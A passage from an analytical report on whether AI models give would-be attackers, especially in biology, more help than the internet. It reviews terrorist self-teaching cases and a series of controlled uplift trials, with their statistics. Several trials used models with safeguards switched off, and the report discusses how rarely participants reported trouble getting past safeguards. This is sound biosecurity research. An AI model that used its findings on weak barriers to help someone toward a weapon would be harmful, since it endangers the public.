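The course depended on two people. Its supposed expert lost his internet access after about two weeks, according to the assistant who posted for him. The assistant continued alone for another two weeks and then disappeared, leaving the second part of the course unfinished. Stenersen considered this reliance on one or two instructors the main weakness of such courses. She thought the threat from individual terrorists would grow if groups taught as systematically as commercial distance-learning companies do.

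She also argued that the forums were useful mainly because they showed people where to start, rather than for their technical content, much of which a determined person could find elsewhere. This meant they could attract people without the skill or patience for long research. Her account supports the claim that guided assistance existed before AI, but it also shows how scarce that assistance was. A chatbot can teach any number of people at once, and it doesn't stop being available after a month. If its advice is sound and its safeguards don't stop it, it removes the shortage that ended the 2011 course.

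Stenersen later wrote in *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* that online material had become more instructive over the previous ten years, which made self-study easier, especially for people acting alone. Interactive sessions had become less common on open platforms, though they may have moved to encrypted apps, where researchers know little about what happens. The published record may therefore understate how much personal help people were getting before chatbots.

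In *Beyond the Internet*, Michael Kenney (2010) is more sceptical about what any online material can teach. He disputes what he calls the conventional wisdom that militants could prepare for attacks online without real-world training. He distinguishes *techne*, technical knowledge that a manual can set out in explicit steps, from *mētis*, which is close to tacit knowledge but tied to a particular place. Mētis includes the street sense needed to go unnoticed there. He argues that the internet spreads techne well but is not much use for mētis.

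For the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police officers and intelligence analysts. He compares the 2005 London bombings, in which 56 people died, with the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow two years later. Medical doctors were behind the failed attacks, while he calls the 2005 bombers petty criminals. Formal education evidently did not substitute for the relevant skills. It is less clear how much the 2005 bombers could have learned from the internet, since two of them had trained in Pakistan.

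Stenersen also argues that practice builds skill but exposes people to neighbours and investigators, while people who avoid practice make mistakes that police can notice. He describes a three-man cell in Ohio that faced a version of this problem in 2004 and 2005. Its members downloaded training videos and manuals but couldn't use them well or judge their quality, so they looked for a trainer and found a man who was working undercover for the FBI.

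A chatbot could have answered some of their questions without putting them in touch with the agent. Hall sees the anonymity of the internet as an advantage for terrorists, but Jacobsen, in *Terrorism in cyberspace*, finds that it also creates mistrust and makes it harder for them to keep to a coherent strategy. Someone who asks a chatbot doesn't have to wonder whether a fellow plotter is an informant, but the company running the chatbot may be able to see the conversation.

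It is harder to say how AI affects the risk of being caught while practising. Good advice might reduce the number of failed attempts and so the chances of being noticed. It might also persuade people who would otherwise only have read to start practising, and some of them would get caught. Kenney and Stenersen studied manuals and human instructors, so their work can't settle the point. They also looked mainly at jihadists, some of whom had the option of a training camp. The internet may have mattered more to people with no group to train them.

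### The Norwegian attacker

The man who bombed Oslo in July 2011 and then shot people at a youth camp had no previous training in making explosives and is assumed to have taught himself, Stenersen writes. In a detailed diary, he claimed to have spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying instructions on the internet, and then two months making the explosives.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey use his success with complex chemical work to question how much tacit knowledge matters. They draw on his case and on past efforts to write down laboratory methods for viruses to identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can put into words. They then conversed with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a test task in virology. They conclude that models can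 already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

The case is good evidence against the view that such work always requires a teacher. It doesn't show that practical skill is unnecessary, since he could have picked it up during two months of work. Kenney would expect someone to learn that way, but with a high risk of being discovered while practicing. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to work with living organisms. The conversations show only what the models can write.

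There is also a selection problem, because people study this man for having succeeded, and nobody knows how many others read similar pages and got nowhere. Stenersen describes one of them, José Padilla, an American member of Al-Qaeda who lacked the judgement to plan alone. In 2001 he suggested building a nuclear bomb from instructions he had found on the internet, and his superiors told him to try a conventional attack. The public web may have been useless to almost everyone who tried what the Norwegian did, even though it was enough for him.

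The case supports the view that AI adds little, because public information was enough for him and he didn't need an AI system to bring the facts together. But 200 hours in two weeks is more than 14 hours a day. Even if he exaggerated, few people would keep that up for a project that might fail. Stenersen says success of this kind takes high motivation, patience and intelligence. Of these, AI guidance could most plausibly reduce the need for patience.

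How much the guidance would help depends on the person. Suppose it cut 200 hours of reading to 20. At his claimed pace, that would have saved him 12 or 13 days out of about ten and a half weeks. Someone who could spare only ten hours a week would finish the reading in two weeks instead of 20, with far less time to lose interest. Both would still have to do the practical work, and the diary and the conversations with the models cannot show how much advice would shorten that work.

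### Two arguments that are easy to confuse

People who compare AI with the internet may mean that AI adds little to what the internet already offers. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a commentary on an early OpenAI trial, takes this view, calling GPT-4 "barely more helpful than the web" and likening language models to web search and spreadsheet software, which could also help people who want to do harm. If AI does add little, its marginal risk over the web is low, at least for the tasks and models in question. A later model could add more, which researchers can test with another trial.

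They may instead mean that AI adds a great deal, but that the internet did too. This claim about precedent is compatible with a high marginal risk. For example, of 10,000 attempts at some harmful task, two might succeed with print alone, ten with the web and 50 with AI. Each technology would multiply the number of successes by five, so in that sense the two changes are equally large. But the web would add eight successes and AI would add 40, because AI would be multiplying the web's ten successes rather than print's two.

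The internet's record is reassuring about AI only if the internet did little harm and whatever limited that harm will also limit harm from AI. The evidence on bombings is compatible with the first claim but doesn't establish it. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what limited the harm from online manuals. If readers didn't know where to start, couldn't recognise bad advice and had nobody reliable to ask, a good AI adviser would reduce those obstacles. If the main obstacles were materials, manual skill and the risk of being caught, conversation alone would reduce them much less. Stenersen's forums suggest that the first group of obstacles mattered, and Kenney's interviews suggest that the second did.

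Congress decided that some ways of sharing these instructions needed a new law, even though anyone could already find them in a library, so the precedent doesn't show that governments should do nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, the Justice Department's study helped to win passage of the law. It prohibits teaching people to make such weapons if the teacher intends the information to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way.

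## Trials of planning and problem solving with AI and with the internet

Would-be bombers were not assigned manuals at random, so their cases can't separate the effect of a manual from what its reader already knew or could do. Trials with random assignment can, and researchers have run several since 2023. In the trials described here, participants wrote plans or answered questions at a desk and handled no materials.

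### The first three studies

The student experiment that *Propaganda or Science* criticised was a class exercise at MIT, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four people questioned several chatbots for an hour, and the results are what they reported at the end. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, but students could also run searches on their own devices. No group used search alone, so the exercise doesn't measure uplift over internet search. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible once somebody credibly identified them, though they also wrote that chatbots couldn't yet reliably take a non-expert through the whole process.

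In a RAND trial reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) divided 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models into 15 teams to plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams used only the internet, while others also had a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the language models then available "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

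OpenAI ran a larger trial with individuals instead of teams. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*, the participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They completed five tasks corresponding to stages in creating a biological threat, and graders scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and innovation, each out of ten. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 with limited safeguards, according to *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search in aiding bioweapon*, so refusals were less likely to hide what the model could do.

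GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes these gains as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. The experts' larger gain is consistent with the later reports that models sped up specialists and confused novices, but neither gain was statistically significant.

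Trials of this size could easily miss a useful amount of help. If individual scores in the OpenAI trial typically varied by two points around the average, a comparison of 25 people with 25 others would need a gap of about 1.1 points to reach statistical significance, so the experts' 0.88-point gap would fall short even if it were real. In RAND's trial, with 15 teams split about evenly, the gap would have to be slightly larger than the typical spread between teams. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both organisations may also have overstated their results. RAND had tested only whether people could produce a plan, but drew a conclusion about the risk of an attack.

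### A review of the early evidence

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed these three studies and a test that Anthropic ran on its Claude 3 model. They judged that the language models then available didn't meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. Two of them, Kapoor and Bommasani, also worked on the marginal risk framework, and the review applies the same reasoning. Several of the other authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in lighter rules.

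Peppin and colleagues had little evidence to review. Of the three studies with an internet comparison, two found no significant uplift. In the third, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving the number of participants or saying whether the result was significant. One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three, so any weakness in its methods could have affected every result. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that the research was at an early stage. Their review gives good reason to doubt confident claims that chatbots had already raised the risk, but studies this small are also weak evidence that they hadn't.

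Like Lentzos and colleagues, they add that information is only part of what an attacker needs. Better trials of planning would not answer this objection. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no study that had measured whether help with information also helped with the later stages. A laboratory trial with 153 novices has since tested part of that link and found no significant overall gain.

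### Anthropic's trials in 2025

By 2025 the models were much better, and Anthropic got a different result. It ran several controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

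Participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. The drop in critical failures may matter more than the higher scores, because a plan that gets nine steps out of ten right might earn 90% of the marks and still be useless if the tenth step is wrong. For the same reason, a plan with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. Amodei's statement that models were doubling or tripling the likelihood of success may rest partly on trials like these, which measure the quality of a plan.

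Anthropic attributes the change since RAND's 2023 experiment mainly to better models. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in other ways. For example, RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to answer, whereas Anthropic switched refusals off. Nobody appears to have repeated the RAND trial with only the model changed.

Anthropic also tested its own product and used the results in deciding to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Outsiders have reason to want an independent trial with more people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) discuss Anthropic's work and criticize earlier uplift studies for extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 participants.

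### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and from SecureBio, where Götting works. They wanted to see what novices could do with several models and plenty of time. "In silico" means on a computer, and none of the work took place in a laboratory.

Two groups of novices took part. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer computing tasks. Most of these 47 did one task each, either with models or without. The available models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Claude, and participants could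 compare the models' answers.

The control group could search the web but had to avoid the AI summaries that Google places above its results. The researchers logged use of the models on their own platform but couldn't rule out cheating elsewhere. However, most of the people answering written questions worked in person for an hourly wage and had little to gain from cheating.

| Task set | Subject | Tasks | Time limit per task | Average scores |
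|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in several parts | 1 | 13 hours | 53.4% with models, 58.2% without |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming for laboratory work | 3 | 5 hours | 77.8% with models, 16.7% without, on the task with the widest gap |
| World Class Biology | Research problems | 20 | 6 hours | Higher with models |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours | 27.7% with models, 5.1% without; experts 22.2% |
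| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours | 41.3% with models, 10.4% without; experts 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours | 25.3% with models, lower without; experts 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | Practical research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours | 42.2% with models, lower without |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours | 27.8% with models, lower without |

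Novices with language models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight question sets. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison with experts favors the novices, because they could spend an hour and a half on a question for which the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes, and the experts couldn't use language models or ask colleagues.

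The marking scheme also makes the gains look bigger. A typical question in the virology test has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if the participant identifies every true one and no false ones. With five statements, guessing at random would succeed 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵), so the control group's 5.1% was hardly better than guessing. If the statements were independent, a person who judged 55% of them correctly would get about 5% of such questions right, and one who judged 77% correctly would get about 27%. That improvement in judging statements is substantial but much less striking than a fivefold rise. The five-step task showed the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit instead, novices with models still did better.

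Ten people produced nearly 400 of the answers, which makes them weaker evidence than 400 answers from different people would be. Only one participant attempted each question from Humanity's Last Exam, so the two conditions used different questions from that exam. The study is still better evidence than the early trials, because the gain appeared across many kinds of problem and was far larger than chance would explain.

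### What an odds ratio of 4.16 means

The study's summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than success rates, so it does not mean that they were right 4.16 times as often.

If p is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are p / (1 − p), the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219. To turn odds back into a chance, divide them by one plus themselves:

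0.219 / 1.219 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

This is close to the rise Zhang and colleagues report, from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often as those without them. Applying the confidence interval to the same 5% gives a range of about 12% to 27%.

The same odds ratio can describe very different changes, depending on where people start.

| Success without models | Success with models, at an odds ratio of 4.16 | Ratio of success rates |
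|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18.0% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 80.6% | 1.6 |

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but much larger when success is common. Statisticians often use odds ratios because success rates can't exceed 100%, which can limit an ordinary ratio. Nobody can be right 4.16 times as often as a person who is right half the time, for example. But the 4.16 figure is easy to confuse with the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, which here would be about 3.5.

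### Where the gain came from

On the long virology task, participants in both conditions received the published paper that the task was based on, and the models' advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned the task from searching into reading. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tasks may come from finding the right source, which a good librarian or a lucky search could also do. The result is a reason to run the same comparison on other tasks, but it comes from a single task with 15 participants. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, some models refused to help, and the models hadn't received the paper.

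Other evidence suggests that the models did more than search. Zhang and colleagues had AI systems classify the participants' written answers without telling the systems who had used a model. Answers from people with models were 37 percentage points more likely to show the correction of a major error, though the confidence interval ran from about 6 to 67 points. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they did their own research. However, participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection. If the classification is right, many users didn't notice that the models helped them most with the kind of troubleshooting that Amodei has in mind.

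Models also made people more confident. Among answers that participants said they were completely sure of, about 45% were right with models and about 35% without. Confidence was a somewhat better sign that an answer was right for people who had models, but more than half of their certain answers were still wrong. Such errors can do more harm in a long project than on a test, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer may spend weeks acting on it.

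Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. They conclude that safeguards barely hinder such use, but the figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Many of the questions concerned ordinary biology, so participants who didn't mention a refusal may never have asked for anything that a safeguard was meant to block.

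### Why the models often did better alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave the questions directly to the models, and on most tests the best model alone scored higher than novices using models. On the test of routine molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

The most likely explanation is that novices couldn't tell when to trust the advice. Of those with models, 83% tried to verify the advice, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Checking is sensible, but someone who knows little about the subject will sometimes reject a correct answer or believe the wrong model. Suppose a novice who ignores the model is right 5% of the time, and one who copies it is right 49.2% of the time. Novices who copied it on just under half of the questions and answered the rest themselves would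 score about 25%, which is what novices with models scored on the molecular biology test. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

There were exceptions. On the pathogen test, novices with models scored 41.3%, almost the same as the average for models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone and 10.7% for the average model. The novices seem to have improved on the models' answers there, perhaps by comparing several models or looking things up, although the result is based on only 18 questions.

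On most of the tests, though, novices would have scored higher by submitting the best model's answers unchanged. This suggests that the study underestimates how much the same models could help people who had learned to use them, as one interviewee in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* expected.

The models' scores are a less reliable guide to a real project. Test writers have already worked out what to ask, supplied the relevant details and made sure that a correct answer exists. A novice planning a project from scratch has to do all of that. Relman's chatbot raised problems without being asked, so models may do some of this work too, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure it.

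### Setting a threshold in advance

Researchers who find a gain must still decide whether it is big enough to matter, and a company might be tempted to choose the answer after seeing the results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) propose setting the criteria beforehand. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The team came from Amazon, which develops its own models, and Nemesys Insights, which specialises in CBRN threats.

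The researchers measure uplift against other publicly available research and tools, using two comparisons. In the first, a group of novices writes plans with a model from the start, and the researchers compare these with plans by people who have only a search engine. In the second, another group writes plans without a model and revises them with one the next day, and the researchers compare each person's two plans. They count uplift as material only if both comparisons show a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure.

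This trial was far larger than the earlier trials of planning, with 527 participants and 67 expert graders who didn't know which plans had involved a model. The researchers tested one unreleased model, which met the threshold for material uplift only for radiological weapons. For chemical weapons, people with the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but their technical work showed no uplift. The model gave no material uplift for biological or nuclear weapons. Amazon added protections before release, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

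The chemical results show why expert-sounding advice is poor evidence of uplift. Graders rated 69% of the chemical plans made with the model as equivalent to expert-level instruction or better, yet those plans weren't materially better than those made with a search engine. For biological weapons, the figure was only 19%. Lentzos and colleagues could reasonably cite the chemical result to support their view that people who search well can find much of the material anyway.

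The framework has weaknesses. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day. Requiring success in both comparisons reduces the risk of a false alarm for this reason, but makes it easier to miss a model that helps people start from nothing and adds little to a finished plan. "No material uplift" is also compatible with a gain of 8% of the scale, which might matter for a very destructive weapon. Gupta and colleagues expect that researchers will have to recalibrate the thresholds as people's starting abilities improve.

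### When everyone already has AI

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's model Beam, describes a trial with no internet-only group. The company gave 20 people without scientific or technical education five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical virology project, using only an AI model for help. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3; anyone can download the weights of either model. An expert marked the plans against 14 indicators.

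Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

That reading is fair for most of the participants, even without an internet group, because nobody could have scored below zero with a search engine. The exception is the participant who scored 56, who may be more informative than the others when the worry is that a rare person will succeed. One high score in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and without a control group we can't tell whether that person would have done as well with the internet. Working alone, Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly in a recent version of the pathogen test, against a comparison figure of 31% for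 experts, so the low scores don't mean that the models had little knowledge.

Reflection AI chose its comparison to assess what releasing Beam would change. Its policy rates a model's risk as limited if the model doesn't materially add to the threat relative to similar open models. That's a reasonable question for a developer to ask, because if Kimi K3 is already available, a determined person could use it instead of Beam. Releasing Beam may then change almost nothing, even if both models help far more than the web does.

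Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with the web alone, 18% with the open models already available, and 25% with a new model.

| Baseline | Success before the new model | Success with it | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The web without AI | 5% | 25% | 5.0 | 200 |
| The web and existing open models | 18% | 25% | 1.4 | 70 |

Both rows describe the same model. The first estimates how much AI as a whole has added to the web, and the second estimates how much one more release would add. The second row's baseline tends to rise, because a developer can't recall the copies of a model's weights after publishing them. Each release therefore becomes part of the comparison for the next.

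A person who types a question into a search engine may receive guided assistance from an AI summary without having chosen to use AI, though Google can change or withdraw its summaries. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group how to avoid these summaries. Their trial therefore compares AI with a version of the web that people now have to take extra steps to use.

Researchers will find it harder to recreate the web as it was before AI. Hiding AI summaries doesn't remove pages that people have written with AI, and participants in the control group may use what they learned from years of using chatbots. Both would reduce the measured uplift, although the AI group's familiarity with chatbots would increase it.

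A trial with three groups could answer both questions. One group would have the web with as little AI as possible, another would have the tools already available to the public, and the third would have those tools and the new model. Reflection AI's trial had two groups with AI, so adding a third with only a search engine would have allowed a comparison with the web, although a group of ten would still have been too small.

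## A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people spent the summer of 2025 trying to teach themselves laboratory biology. About half had access to the same generation of chatbots that had more than tripled novices' accuracy on written questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

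### How the trial worked

Participants worked in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, over 39 sessions between June and August. They had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together these tasks model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial doesn't cause disease and is simpler to make than influenza. Hong and colleagues treated the middle three tasks as the core, and their main measure was how many people completed all three.

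The participants got safety training, a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They had to choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The materials and equipment were already in the building, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people buy materials or set up a laboratory.

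Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so the scientists who judged them couldn't tell which group they came from. The researchers lowered the required yield for the virus task after the trial ended, because they had given participants too little starting material. They did this before knowing which group had produced which results.

The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI search summaries. The internet group could read forums but couldn't post on them, and nobody could email or message anyone for advice. The internet group's access to information was therefore almost entirely passive, which allows a clean comparison with guided assistance. The restrictions also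 make the web look slightly less useful than it is, because a real novice can ask strangers for help, as Stenersen's forum users did.

None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but they weren't typical of the public. About four-fifths were undergraduates, half came from biological subjects, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115 on a scale where 100 is normal. They were closer to the technically educated outsider in Amodei's estimate than to the loner.

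### Four completions against five

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling of the success rate).

The range is this wide because only nine people finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more completions in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.48. Even if AI doubled the success rate from 4% to 8%, the AI group would still have fewer completions than the internet group in about one in ten trials of this size.

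Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They recruited enough people to detect a difference between success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6%. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise to about 12%.

The result rules out very large effects. A fivefold rise is well outside the interval, and the largest increase within it is about seven extra completions per 100 people.

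Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

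The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed. Four successes among 77 people are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%, let alone 27%. They were less clearly wrong about how much AI multiplies the number, because their median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. Their later revisions were suitably small. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

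### Where the AI group did better

The individual tasks had more completions, and on most of them the AI group was ahead.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
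| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell task. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80% against 63%) and significant (p = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues tested each task separately without using a stricter significance threshold. If AI never helped, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time.

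Because the numbers were small, they also combined the five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimate that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which under the model has a 95% chance of containing the true value, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) Under the same model, there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

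For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model estimates 1.32 because better results on other tasks raise the estimate. This is a reasonable way to use limited data if AI helps with different tasks by similar amounts, but the DNA task gives some reason to doubt that it does.

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them and behind only at the final step of the DNA task. Active Site counts the steps differently and reports a lead at 16 of 17. The steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a single early lead can carry through the whole task. The consistent lead is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were 22 separate coin tosses, in which case it would happen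 by luck about once in 180,000 tries. From their own analysis of how far people got, Hong and colleagues estimate an 81% to 96% chance that the advantage is real, depending on the task.

These results are some evidence that AI removes an early barrier. More people with AI started the tasks, worked out an approach and moved on to the bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, since eight weeks is short and a determined person could carry on for longer. In this trial, though, people with AI didn't complete the whole sequence more often.

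AI also didn't enable people to do something that nobody could do without it. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat zero completions without AI as a sign of a new capability, but five novices completed the core tasks with no AI and no teacher.

### Faster requests for materials, but no more correct

The DNA task reveals the most about guidance because participants had to examine genetic sequences and decide which pieces to combine before doing anything by hand. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that AI would raise success at this task from 58.5% to 85.5%, the largest gain they assumed for any core task, but it was the only task on which the AI group did worse.

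People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for the cell task but often generated wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for the DNA task. A chatbot can select and adapt information for the user, as in the boiler example, but if it does this badly, the user reaches the next stage sooner with the wrong materials.

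Participants in both groups called YouTube helpful more often than any other resource, including any single chatbot. The AI group could divide its votes among several chatbots, so this doesn't show that video was more useful than AI as a whole. The result does fit the idea that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups had access to videos that demonstrate these skills, which were on the public web before chatbots existed.

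Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day, so lack of use doesn't explain the result. But 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. People who used the chatbots more were not significantly more likely to succeed with cells. That is weak evidence against the chatbots, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI lowered their opinion of how much it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

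### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with experience in a biology laboratory, to make bacteria produce a particular protein. The work took three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model.

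On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Everyone who failed could try again. The paper reports one more success in each group, which would bring the internet group's total to two of five, but it gives that total as three. After two attempts, four of five had succeeded with AI and either two or three of five without it.

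Specialists also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the success rates don't measure what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the study was too small for a statistical conclusion, and they doubt that such studies should aim for one. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, so researchers should focus on recording where people get stuck and how they use the AI. Those records would be useful, but researchers would still need a control group to find out whether AI helps people beyond what the web already provides.

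The researchers' observations of the chatbots are more useful than the success rates. In early tests, they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. A complete novice can see that a machine has no red button, but can't recognize a wrong choice of DNA sequence without already knowing how to read one.

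### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Hong and colleagues' result has two main explanations: the importance of practical skill and the difficulty of checking advice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Semafor in 2023 that AI couldn't replace experience gained at the bench. She also says, in the magazine article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), that a user who needs a model's help won't know when the model is giving bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the magazine that the chatbots would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

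More accurate advice from better models will help novices a great deal if they fail because they can't recognise bad advice, since there will be less of it, but only a little if they fail because they can't do the work by hand. As in the five-step task, small improvements multiply. Over ten decisions, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right in about 35% of projects, while one that is right 99% of the time does so in about 90%.

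Researchers at SecureBio think that people exaggerate the practical barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak objected that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty, including both muscle memory and expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't. With their colleagues, they estimate that a person can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days under supervision, or in weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is poor protection.

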